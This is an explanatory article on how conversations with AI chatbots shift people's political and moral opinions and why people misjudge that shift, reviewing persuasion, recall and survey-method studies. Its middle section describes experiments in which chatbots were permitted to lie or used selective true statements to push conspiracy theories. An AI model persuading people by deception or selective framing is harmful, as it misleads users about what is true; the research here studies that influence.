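# Felt and actual belief change after conversations with AI

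## Belief change, introspection and conversations with AI

People who discuss a moral or political question with an AI chatbot often change their opinion, and they can be mistaken about how much it changed and what changed it. Suppose a survey asks a woman how strongly she agrees, on a scale from 0 to 100, that her country should legalise assisted dying. She answers 40, a mild disagreement. She then discusses the question with a chatbot for ten minutes, and it tells her about safeguards she had not heard of and countries that already allow the practice. When the survey asks again, she answers 55. Yet if a friend asked whether the chatbot had changed her mind, she would say no, and that she had always more or less thought that.

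Her measured change is 15 points, the difference between her rating after the conversation and her recorded prior (the view the survey recorded beforehand). Her felt change, how far she believes her view moved, is close to zero because her recalled prior (the view she remembers having held) has risen to about the same level as her present view. Her actual change is the part the conversation caused, which can't be measured for a single person. Her rating might have moved a few points anyway, because she had second thoughts or answered carelessly the first time. Researchers estimate actual change for groups by comparing people who had the conversation with people who did not.

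Her remark may not be simply wrong. Many people have never put a fixed number on their view of assisted dying, and her 40 may have been a rough summary of considerations she already felt on both sides. But a chatbot arguing the other way might have moved her to 30 and left her just as sure that she had always thought so.

### Beliefs, attitudes and introspection

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that some countries allow assisted dying. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a policy or a politician. Philosophers disagree about whether moral judgements are beliefs, attitudes or a mixture of both, but psychologists measure all three in much the same way, by asking people for a rating.

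Ratings are useful because a person's degree of confidence, or how sure they are that a claim is true, can change a good deal without the person changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes the side people take from how strongly they hold it. In 21.0% of cases participants switched to the AI's opposing side, and in 28.7% they kept their side and held it more strongly after the AI had agreed with them. In 22.1% nothing changed, and in 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position. An average shift can therefore hide movement in both directions. Participants also misperceived fairly often which side the AI had taken, and someone who gets that wrong will find it hard to tell whether they have moved towards it.

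Introspection is observing and reporting one's own thoughts and feelings. It works best for present states, such as being annoyed or unsure. Detecting a change of view also takes memory, because a person has to compare what she thinks now with what she thought before. Identifying the cause is harder still. To say that a chatbot changed her view is to make a claim about what she would have thought without it, which introspection cannot reveal. Self-monitoring, which means watching one's own mind for signs of influence in order to accept or resist it, therefore requires more than introspection.

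### How far conversations with AI move people

A 15-point shift is ordinary in current experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated shifts of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among those who disagreed.

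The amount of information accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the versions that the researchers tried. Models persuaded people more when they made more checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional change. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. This fits poorly with the idea that AI persuades people through psychological tricks. It also makes the influence harder to notice in oneself, because being persuaded this way would feel much like learning something.

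Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The table shows each human group's effect relative to a control conversation, and how much more the AI persuaded participants.

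| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who began on the opposing side, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24–34% in the groups who talked with humans. Speed and volume account for much of this difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers later coached the debaters for another eight hours and limited the AI to human length and speed. Under those conditions, the AI's lead over the debaters disappeared.

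Most of the change fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though by then the human persuaders' effect was undetectable.

It is also unclear how much of this happens outside paid studies, where people have agreed to argue with a machine. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever they discussed it. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people), and the eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted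 them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The stealth chatbot raised its arguments only when the topic came up, so its users may have seen few of them. The result is still somewhat reassuring about hidden influence in everyday use, but not about the woman in the example, because she went looking for a discussion.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the strong results in studies have not shown up as persuasion in the world at all. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that an AI's effect on what people think does not predict its effect on what they do, such as signing a petition. In one of its experiments, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to change their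 behaviour. A change in someone's rating is therefore evidence that their opinion changed, but only weak evidence of any further effect.

Conversations with AI can also change moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot reasoned from rules that nobody may break, and the other from what produces the most well-being overall. Each group moved towards its own chatbot's reasoning. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

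Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a similar result with only 53 participants. They rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For acts that participants had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after a short chat and was 6.8 two weeks later. However, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice, which could also explain the fall. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation, but the experiment by Lyu and colleagues is stronger evidence because the direction in which the chatbot pushed was chosen at random.

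### Influence for better and for worse

These figures don't measure whether people ended up with better opinions, though sometimes people plainly do. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, an AI that argued from facts and evidence lowered confidence in conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs. It worked about equally well whether the researchers presented it as an AI tool or as a human expert.

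Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it, with permission to lie. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The participants' impressions gave them no reason to distrust the chatbot promoting the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's, credited it with more new information and found it no more biased.

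Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments did help. When Costello and colleagues gave the standard GPT-4o this instruction, the increase in belief shrank from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while debunking worked roughly as well as before. Fact-checking rated only 5.9% of the promoting chatbot's claims as outright false under this instruction, yet the chatbot still nudged people towards theories that were overwhelmingly false. It probably did so partly by using true statements selectively, so a listener could check every claim and still be misled.

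Everyday chatbots also influence people when they haven't been told to persuade anyone. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with six leading models or, in the control group, talk about travel. They used deliberative polls as a standard of good influence. In these polls, ordinary citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and debate with one another before giving their opinions again. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts after talking with an AI tended to resemble the shifts in those polls. This is encouraging, but the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that similar shifts in opinion do not prove that people changed their minds through a similar process.

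How a belief changes matters to the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to bypass that inspection.

### The five tasks of self-monitoring

For the woman with the 55 to guard herself by watching her own mind, she would have to do five things.

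1. Remember the earlier view. She needs the 40, or at least the fact that she leaned against. If memory hands her a 55, she has no change to find.

2. Notice the change. Someone can remember an old opinion perfectly well and never set it beside the new one. People do sometimes notice: about 44% of those who discussed policy with a chatbot in the study by Hewitt and colleagues said that it had changed their views. That figure alone does not reveal whether they were the people who had moved. Teng and colleagues concluded that their participants were unaware of the influence, on the ground that they rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as equally convincing. This is thin evidence, since a person may find a chatbot unconvincing and know quite well that her opinion has shifted, or the reverse.

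3. Trace the cause. Her view may have moved because of the safeguards, the chatbot's fluent manner or a relative's illness the month before. To sort these out she has to answer a counterfactual question: what would she have said had the conversation never taken place?

4. Judge whether the cause was a good reason. An accurate and relevant fact about safeguards is a good reason to reconsider, and an invented one is not. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

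5. Correct for it. If the reason was a bad one, she has to move back, and by roughly the right amount. Returning to 40 might be too much if half of what she heard was sound. Even help from outside does not simply restore the old view. When Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot rebut the first one's falsehoods, belief in the conspiracy theory dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. For a false theory that is a welcome overshoot, but a person correcting herself on assisted dying would have no way to know whether she had overshot.

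The tasks build loosely on one another. A person who has forgotten her old view cannot work out how far she moved, but she can still examine an argument as it arrives and reject it. Judging the cause is the task that moral questions make hardest. A fact-checker can establish afterwards that a conspiracy theory was false and that the chatbot misled people, but nobody can look up how harshly to judge a manager who promotes a relative, or whether 40 or 55 is the better answer on assisted dying.

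How people should approach a persuasive AI depends partly on how well they perform these tasks. If they could feel undue influence as it happened, they could weigh every argument on its merits. Otherwise, they may need to choose a general rule for discounting arguments before the conversation begins, and accept that it will reject some good arguments along with bad ones.

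## How felt and actual belief change are measured

To measure how well people keep track of their own opinions, researchers need three ratings on the same scale: the recorded prior, the rating after the conversation and the recalled prior.

- Measured change = rating afterwards − recorded prior
- Felt change = rating afterwards − recalled prior
- Error = felt change − measured change
- Actual change = average measured change in the group that had the conversation − average measured change in a control group

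Some researchers measure felt change with a direct question, such as "How far did this conversation change your view?", instead of asking participants to recall their earlier belief.

Suppose a group of people rate a policy at 30 out of 100 on average, discuss it with a chatbot that favours it, and then rate it at 45. When a researcher asks what they thought beforehand, their average answer is 41. The measured change is 45 − 30 = 15 and the felt change is 45 − 41 = 4. The error is 4 − 15 = −11, so they underestimate their measured change by 11 points. A control group that chats about something else rises by 3 points over the same period, so the actual change is 15 − 3 = 12.

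The size of the participants' error depends on what they were trying to judge. If they were judging how far their view had moved, the correct answer was 15 points, and they underestimated it by 11. If they were judging how far the chatbot had moved them, the correct answer was 12 points, and they underestimated it by 8.

The later rating also cancels out of the error, because (45 − 41) − (45 − 30) = 30 − 41. So when felt change is calculated from a remembered rating, the error comes entirely from misremembering the earlier rating. A direct question about change doesn't depend on memory in this way, so someone can answer it inaccurately even if they remember the 30 correctly.

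If half the group overestimate their change by 10 points and half underestimate it by 10, the average error is zero even though everyone was wrong, so it helps to report the typical size of the errors as well. If the chatbot argues against the policy, movement towards its position is negative, and a negative error no longer means an underestimate. Scoring movement towards the chatbot's position as positive in every case solves this.

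### Why one person's actual change cannot be observed

In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) define the effect of a piece of information on one person as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the attitude she would express if she knew the information and Y(0) is the attitude she would express if she did not. Nobody can observe both, because she either knows the information or she doesn't. The attitude she reported before the conversation is not quite Y(0) either, because it was measured earlier than Y(1).

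A missing outcome is sometimes obvious. In Graham and Coppock's example, a skydiver lands safely, and nobody needs an experiment to know what would have happened without the parachute. It is much harder to tell what a person's attitude would otherwise have been. The 12-point average in the invented example could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that half the group moved by 24 and the rest didn't move at all.

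For groups, random assignment avoids the problem. In the *Science* experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues compared only the final ratings of the people who had the persuasive conversation with those of the control group. Because random assignment had made the two groups' starting views about the same, this gives roughly the same answer as comparing changes, and it would work even if nobody had recorded those views.

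*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 Americans in all, on dialogues in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory the participant believes. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 after the dialogue, and by 1.4 points in a control group who talked with the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. Subtracting the control group's change gives an actual change of about 13.2 points.

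### What can create or hide a gap

People seldom give the same rating twice, even when nothing has happened in between. Suppose a woman's settled view is about 36, but she carelessly clicked 30 on the survey. If she later recalls 36, the formula gives her an error of −6, although her memory of her view is more accurate than the record. Slips like this go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out in a group's average error, but they keep the typical size of the errors above zero even if everyone's memory is excellent.

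Regression to the mean is the tendency for an extreme score to be followed by a less extreme one, because extreme scores are often partly due to chance. It matters most when researchers select people by their first rating. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, and the average starting belief was about 81. Some of these people had probably given an unusually high rating that day and would have given a lower one next time without any help from an AI. The control group's ratings fell by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean contributed little.

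Studies of memory also need a control group. A recalled prior is another rating of the same view, so it too tends to be less extreme than the recorded one. If a chatbot persuades strong believers to believe less strongly, their recalled priors will be somewhat lower than their recorded ones. Because this shift is toward their new opinion, it looks just like memory distorted by their present view. A control group who also try to recall their earlier ratings would show how much of the gap arises without any persuasion.

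Participants may also want to please the researcher. Someone who guesses that a study is about persuasion might shift her final rating towards the chatbot's side. If felt change is calculated from that same rating, this inflates felt and measured change equally, so the error stays the same. If she is instead asked directly whether the conversation changed her mind, she may say yes out of politeness when her ratings hardly moved, which creates a gap between felt and measured change. A control group that doesn't talk to a persuasive chatbot gives little protection, because its participants have no chatbot's side to favour.

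One precaution is to disguise the question that matters by mixing it with unrelated ones. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations with AI, participants rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough alongside unrelated questions, including one about climate change, before the conversation. But the survey afterwards revealed which question mattered by asking them to consider the feminism question again in light of their conversation.

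Costello and colleagues told one group beforehand that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief. If participants had mainly been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, this warning should have increased the effect, although it could also have made people more resistant. Belief fell by 9.1 points with the warning and 10.9 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the same team's 2024 experiments, the effect was still there two months later, which politeness seems unlikely to explain.

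The wish to look consistent can instead make people understate how much they changed. A person who remembers that she answered 30 ten minutes ago may now answer 35, even though the chatbot has moved her to 45. Measured change is then too small. Or she may admit to the 45 but claim that she used to think 41, because she doesn't want to seem suggestible. The researcher will then mistake saving face for forgetting. Recording her initial belief weeks before the conversation makes it harder for her to match her old answer, but it leaves more time for other things to change her mind.

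Finally, dropouts can bias the estimate. In the second debunking experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the full dialogue left before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If people who dislike being argued with are more likely to leave, the dialogue will seem more persuasive than it is. Costello and colleagues therefore counted all 26 dropouts as having unchanged beliefs, and the estimated effect was still 12.5 points.

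### Three ways of asking

The question "Did this change your mind?" asks people to compare their current view with an earlier one that they may not remember. For this reason, Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, prefer to ask people to recall their earlier rating. Researchers can check each answer against the record, but recall doesn't show what caused a change. Someone who correctly recalls an earlier rating of 30 knows that she has moved 15 points, but not whether the chatbot was responsible.

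A counterfactual question addresses the cause of a change by asking what a participant would say now if the conversation had never happened. Krügel and colleagues used one to study moral advice from ChatGPT. In the invented example, the correct average answer is 33, because the group would have drifted up 3 points from 30 without the conversation. Researchers know this only from the control group's average, so they can't tell whether an individual's answer is correct.

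Researchers often ask less direct questions too. In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants rated how persuasive the conversation was and whether they had learned something new. Both ratings are about the conversation rather than any change in the participant's own view.

Such answers can still be informative when averaged over many people. The first experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested 15 versions of the conversation, combining five AI models with three sets of conditions. Versions from which participants said they had learned more also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87). Individual misjudgements can cancel out in the averages, so self-reports may rank chatbots correctly even if they are poor guides to any one person's change.

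### What was wrong with direct questions

Pollsters have asked direct questions about change for decades, sometimes with odd results. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a poll asked whether allegations of sexual misconduct made voters more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock doubt that many Alabamians liked him better because of the allegations. Those respondents probably supported him anyway and used the question to say so. This is called response substitution, in which people answer the question they would like to answer (here, how much they support someone) instead of the one about change.

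To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock let some respondents state their level of support before asking whether a piece of information had changed it. This reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. The reduction was larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents, who presumably had less partisan loyalty to express.

Graham and Coppock then compared direct questions with a counterfactual format, in which respondents first gave their opinion and then imagined what they would have said without the information (or with it, if they had not seen it). The researchers point out that a direct question requires people to work out what they think, what they would have thought, and the direction of the difference, all at once. The counterfactual format lets people do one thing at a time.

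The researchers randomly chose who saw the information before giving a first opinion, so they could also estimate its actual effect experimentally. One test concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The table shows how the accusation affected support for him, measured as the average change on a seven-point scale.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
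| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question: "less likely" to support him | 87% | 24% |
| Direct question: "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Direct question: "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
| Average change by the counterfactual format | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Average change in the experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The accusation greatly reduced support for Cornish among Republicans but did not change it among Democrats, few of whom would have voted for him anyway. Answers to the direct question suggested the opposite, that the accusation hurt him among Democrats and hardly mattered to Republicans. The counterfactual answers correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans, but they captured only about half of it and still showed a loss among Democrats that had not occurred.

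Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 such comparisons. The direct question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format did so in 3. According to a later correction notice, *Errata*, two of those three cases involved estimates too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, and the third was the Democrats' answer about Cornish. Several of the true effects were probably tiny, which makes getting the direction wrong less serious than it sounds, but this applies equally to both formats.

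Earlier counterfactual questions had used scales of seven points or fewer, which might miss small changes. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested a scale from 0 to 100 instead. The study randomly assigned 5,011 Americans to answer either a direct or a counterfactual question about Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents. Among Republican primary voters asked directly, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for him, and 16% said less likely. Those given the counterfactual format put their chance of supporting him at 64.1% on average and guessed it would have been 65.7% without the indictment, which implies a small loss of support. Even when a one-point difference counted as a change, far fewer people reported becoming more favourable to their own side in the counterfactual format than in the direct one. There was no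 experiment to compare these answers with, since over 90% of Americans had already heard the news.

The improvement implies that direct questions understate how much people know about themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to a question, so the two groups had the same self-knowledge to draw on and differed only in the question they received.

It is harder to say how much knowledge remains. Graham and Coppock found that the counterfactual estimates differed clearly from the experiment in 6 of the 20 comparisons. The other 14 may also be inaccurate, because eight of the ten tests came from a survey of only 417 people, too few to reveal modest errors. The comparison may make the counterfactual format look slightly more accurate than it is, since its estimates and the experimental ones use the same first answers. Respondents might also guess well without introspection, by imagining how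 people with their politics would react to the news.

People asked directly whether an AI conversation changed their views could overstate or understate the change. Response substitution usually exaggerates it, whereas remembering an old view as too similar to the present one hides it. In a study by Hewitt and colleagues, 44% of participants said a chatbot had changed their views on policy, but some may only have meant that they agreed with it.

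### Testing the first rating

Every formula that uses a recorded prior depends on that record being accurate. There was some reason to doubt its accuracy in the original debunking experiments, because participants rated an AI-written summary of their belief only after they had named a conspiracy theory and written about the evidence that had convinced them.

Writing out the evidence might itself have changed that first rating, perhaps by reminding people of their best arguments or showing them how few they had. The summary was also a problem because it often included the participant's own evidence. Suppose a man rates the statement "The Moon landing was staged, as the waving flag proves." The AI tells him that a rod along the top held the flag out, and his rating drops. He may still believe the landing was staged and only have stopped seeing the flag as proof.

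Costello and colleagues tested each possibility in their first experiment. One group rated their belief before writing about the evidence. In another, the AI's summary left out the participant's specific evidence. The table compares these groups, and a group whose AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, with the standard procedure. The last column gives the estimated difference from the standard procedure and, in brackets, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the researchers' statistical model.

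| Group | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard procedure | 10.9 | – |
| Belief rated before writing about evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Summary without the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| AI told to avoid facts and reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Neither the timing nor the wording of the first rating made a detectable difference to how far ratings fell. Starting ratings were also similar, at 82.5 for people who gave theirs before writing about the evidence and 80.5 under the standard procedure. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, which is over half the effect. The results on wording are more reassuring than those on timing. If people had merely been giving up a piece of evidence, the fall should have been smaller when the statement left that evidence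 out, but it was if anything larger. On timing, the results are still compatible with the usual order having inflated the fall by nearly 5 points, though the best estimate is below 1.

Stopping the AI from using facts and reasoning removed most of the effect. Halving the length of its replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, or telling it to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference.

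Participants gave much the same explanation. After the final rating, the survey asked everyone whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, and they overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. This is weak evidence of accurate self-knowledge, because the survey software had already detected the change for them and the question presupposed that the AI's comments had caused it. The analysis also excluded the group whose AI avoided facts, so everyone in it had just read many facts.

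## Memory for what one used to believe

The woman who now rates assisted dying at 55 must rely on memory to know that she started at 40, unless she kept a note. People seldom memorise their opinions, especially as numbers, so she will probably have to infer what she used to think.

### How people reconstruct an earlier opinion

The psychologist Michael Ross set out an influential account of this process in 1989. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) summarise it in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, people who try to recall an old political position rebuild it from their current one rather than retrieve it. For the woman in the example, this would take three steps.

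1. She consults her present view, which is 55.
2. She considers whether she is likely to have changed, and by how much. Ross called people's assumptions about this implicit theories. The usual assumption is that political views stay much the same over short periods unless something obvious has happened to change them.
3. She infers her earlier view by subtracting the change she assumes from the view she holds now.

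On this account, recalled prior = present view − assumed change. If she assumes no change, she will recall 55 − 0 = 55 and conclude that the chatbot had no effect. If she is convinced that the conversation changed her view a lot, she might assume a change of 30 points, recall a 25 and credit the chatbot with twice the actual change in her ratings. Neither calculation uses her actual earlier rating of 40. Felt change is the present view minus the recalled prior, so it equals the change she assumed at the start.

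In practice, people usually also have some real memories of what they used to think, and their assumption that their views have stayed the same is usually right. Lowenthal and Loewenstein cite a study by Niemi, Katz and Newman (1980), who compared the party that Americans identified with in 1972 and in 1976. About 78% named the same party both times, and 96% of them correctly reported that they had not changed. Of the 22% who had changed, 91% wrongly reported that they had not.

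Overall, about 77% of these people were right about whether their opinions had changed. Answering "no change" for everyone would have been right 78% of the time. But assuming no change gives the wrong answer for people who did change their minds, and they are the group that matters after a persuasive conversation.

Two other habits of mind could produce the same error. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, after learning something, that one knew it all along. If the woman now feels that she always knew about the safeguards for assisted dying, she may also feel that she always took them into account. The other is that people who are calm find it hard to imagine being worked up, so someone whose anger about a policy has cooled may underestimate how strongly they used to oppose it.

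### Testing memory after changing people's minds

Bem and McConnell (1970), in *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena*, asked university students how much control students should have over the courses on offer. A week later, the students wrote essays against the view they had expressed. Those who felt free to refuse tended to move towards the position they had defended. The researchers then asked some students for their present opinion and others for their original one. The recalled opinions resembled the new opinions rather than those given a week earlier. Because each student answered only one of the two questions, nobody could simply have repeated an answer given a moment before.

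Goethals and Reckman (1973) used a live discussion, which is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, they first asked high school students about several social issues, including busing, the policy of sending pupils to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, each student joined a small group of people who shared his or her view. One member, secretly working for the researchers, argued strongly for the other side.

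The students moved towards that member's position. When the researchers then asked them to recall their first answers, their recollections were closer to their new views than to their old ones. Students who had originally favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. The researchers had said they would check the recalled answers against the originals, which gave students little reason to misreport to save face. A control group that had no such discussion remembered its earlier answers accurately, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the result.

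### Memory over months and years

Opinions also drift when no experimenter is trying to change them. *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (Markus, 1986) used a long-running survey of American parents and their children. The survey began in 1965 with 1,669 high school seniors from 97 schools and one or both parents of each, according to *Struggles for Equality*, a later analysis of the same survey. In 1973 and 1982, participants gave their views on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women. In 1982 they also reported what they thought they had said in 1973. Their views had been fairly stable over those nine years, but they remembered them as even more stable.

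Lowenthal and Loewenstein found much the same over two months. They telephoned registered voters in Pennsylvania in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. In both calls, the voters rated from 0 to 100 their support for welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and the presidential candidates Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. About half of the ratings moved by 10 points or more. In October the voters also said whether they thought their position on each topic had changed. The table gives the share who thought it had, calculated from the published results.

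| Topic | Voters whose rating moved 10 points or more | Voters whose rating did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare reform | 17% | 20% |
| Environment | 15% | 11% |
| Bill Clinton | 27% | 22% |
| Bob Dole | 25% | 29% |

Chance could easily have produced all four differences. A voter's report of having changed was therefore almost worthless as evidence that her rating had moved. The voters had done somewhat better in August, when the interviewers asked them to predict their changes. On the environment, 68% of those who expected to change did so, compared with 40% of those who did not expect to.

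But a rating given over the telephone can move 10 points through carelessness, and a voter whose rating moved only for that reason was right to say that their opinion had not changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge this problem, but reply that 28% of the ratings moved by 20 points or more and that people with extreme starting views moved least, which would be odd if everyone were answering at random. Some of the movement was therefore probably real, but we can't tell from this how much.

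### Students who read about spanking

Wolfe and Williams, who prefer recall to direct questions about change, avoided some of this uncertainty by giving people a reason to change. Early in the semester, American psychology students completed an online survey that included the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They rated it from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe), with 5 meaning unsure. For the experiments, the researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first, 128 students took part 7 to 11 weeks after the survey, and in the second, 117 took part after 6 to 10 weeks.

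Each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented one side of the research, chosen at random. The text in favour of spanking described flaws in the studies that had found it harmful, evidence that it makes children more obedient, and bad effects of Sweden's national ban. The text against it described long-term harms and disputed the claims about Sweden. In the first experiment, students read one sentence at a time on a screen. In the second, they read on paper and could take notes, as they would for an exam.

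After some memory tests on the text, the students rated the claim again. The experimenter took that sheet away and gave them another on which to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester.

Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings to combine the two camps. In the table, 1 is the strongest form of a student's original view, whichever side it was on, and higher numbers are weaker forms. The first three rows are the published averages, and the rest are calculated from them using the formulas for measured change, felt change and error.

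| | Experiment 1, agreeing text | Experiment 1, opposing text | Experiment 2, agreeing text | Experiment 2, opposing text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded prior | 2.06 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.18 |
| Rating after reading | 2.48 | 4.02 | 2.65 | 3.92 |
| Recalled prior | 2.48 | 3.58 | 2.75 | 3.48 |
| Measured change | 0.42 | 1.79 | 0.32 | 1.74 |
| Felt change | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Error | −0.42 | −1.35 | −0.42 | −1.30 |

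In the first experiment, students who read a text against their view moved by 4.02 − 2.23 = 1.79 points but remembered moving by only 4.02 − 3.58 = 0.44. The second experiment gave 1.74 and 0.44. Both times, their felt change was about a quarter of their measured change. Their recalled prior lay three quarters of the way from the old view to the new one, so the old view still had some influence on memory, but much less than the new one. (These averages are a safer guide than the article's significance tests, because it prints identical test statistics for different comparisons, presumably by mistake.)

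The students had rated their present view just before recalling the old one, and they might have used that rating as a starting point. Wolfe and Williams report that changing the order of the two questions in later research affected neither answer.

### How much of the error persuasion explains

Some of the error would have occurred without any persuasion. Students who read a text that agreed with them also recalled their earlier view as 0.42 points weaker than the one on record. The researchers had chosen people with extreme ratings, and regression to the mean tends to make any later version of such a rating more moderate. Several weeks had also passed, long enough to forget one answer on a long questionnaire.

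So only the difference between the groups can be due to reading an opposing text instead of an agreeing one. For memory error, that difference is 1.35 − 0.42 = 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.30 − 0.42 = 0.88 in the second, about two thirds of the raw error.

The same subtraction slightly raises the estimate of how much of their change the students noticed. In the first experiment, the opposing text produced 1.37 points more measured change than the agreeing text (1.79 − 0.42) and 0.44 points more felt change. In the second, the differences were 1.42 points (1.74 − 0.32) and 0.54 points. By this fairer comparison, students felt roughly a third of the change that the opposing text caused.

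Even this is uncertain, because neither experiment had a group that read nothing on the subject. If the agreeing text strengthened some students' views, it may also have made them remember their earlier views as more extreme. The ordinary error would then be larger than 0.42 points, and persuasion would account for less of the rest.

Wolfe and Williams argue that the change in belief distorted memory. In their statistical analysis, the type of text was related to errors in recall only through how much the reader's belief had changed. This fits Ross's account, but the analysis overstates the link because the researchers calculated both belief change and memory error from the same answer on the first survey. A student who meant to click 3 on that survey but clicked 1 would appear both to have changed a lot and to have remembered badly.

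Students who understood the text better, recognising more of its sentences or listing more of its evidence, did not seem to recall their old view more accurately. The correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.09, but with about 60 students in each group, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

The topic, spanking, may have made it unusually hard for the students to remember their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams chose it partly because most of the students had no children and were unlikely to be committed to a view. Some may have made up their first rating on the spot and so had hardly any earlier belief to remember. A parent who had argued about spanking for years would probably have done better.

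### Remembering too much change

Ross's account predicts the opposite error in people who expect to have changed. Conway and Ross (1984) tested this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. Students rated their study skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a study skills course or a waiting list. Three weeks later, students who had taken the course recalled their first ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent bias. The course did not raise grades, but the students who took it believed it had helped.

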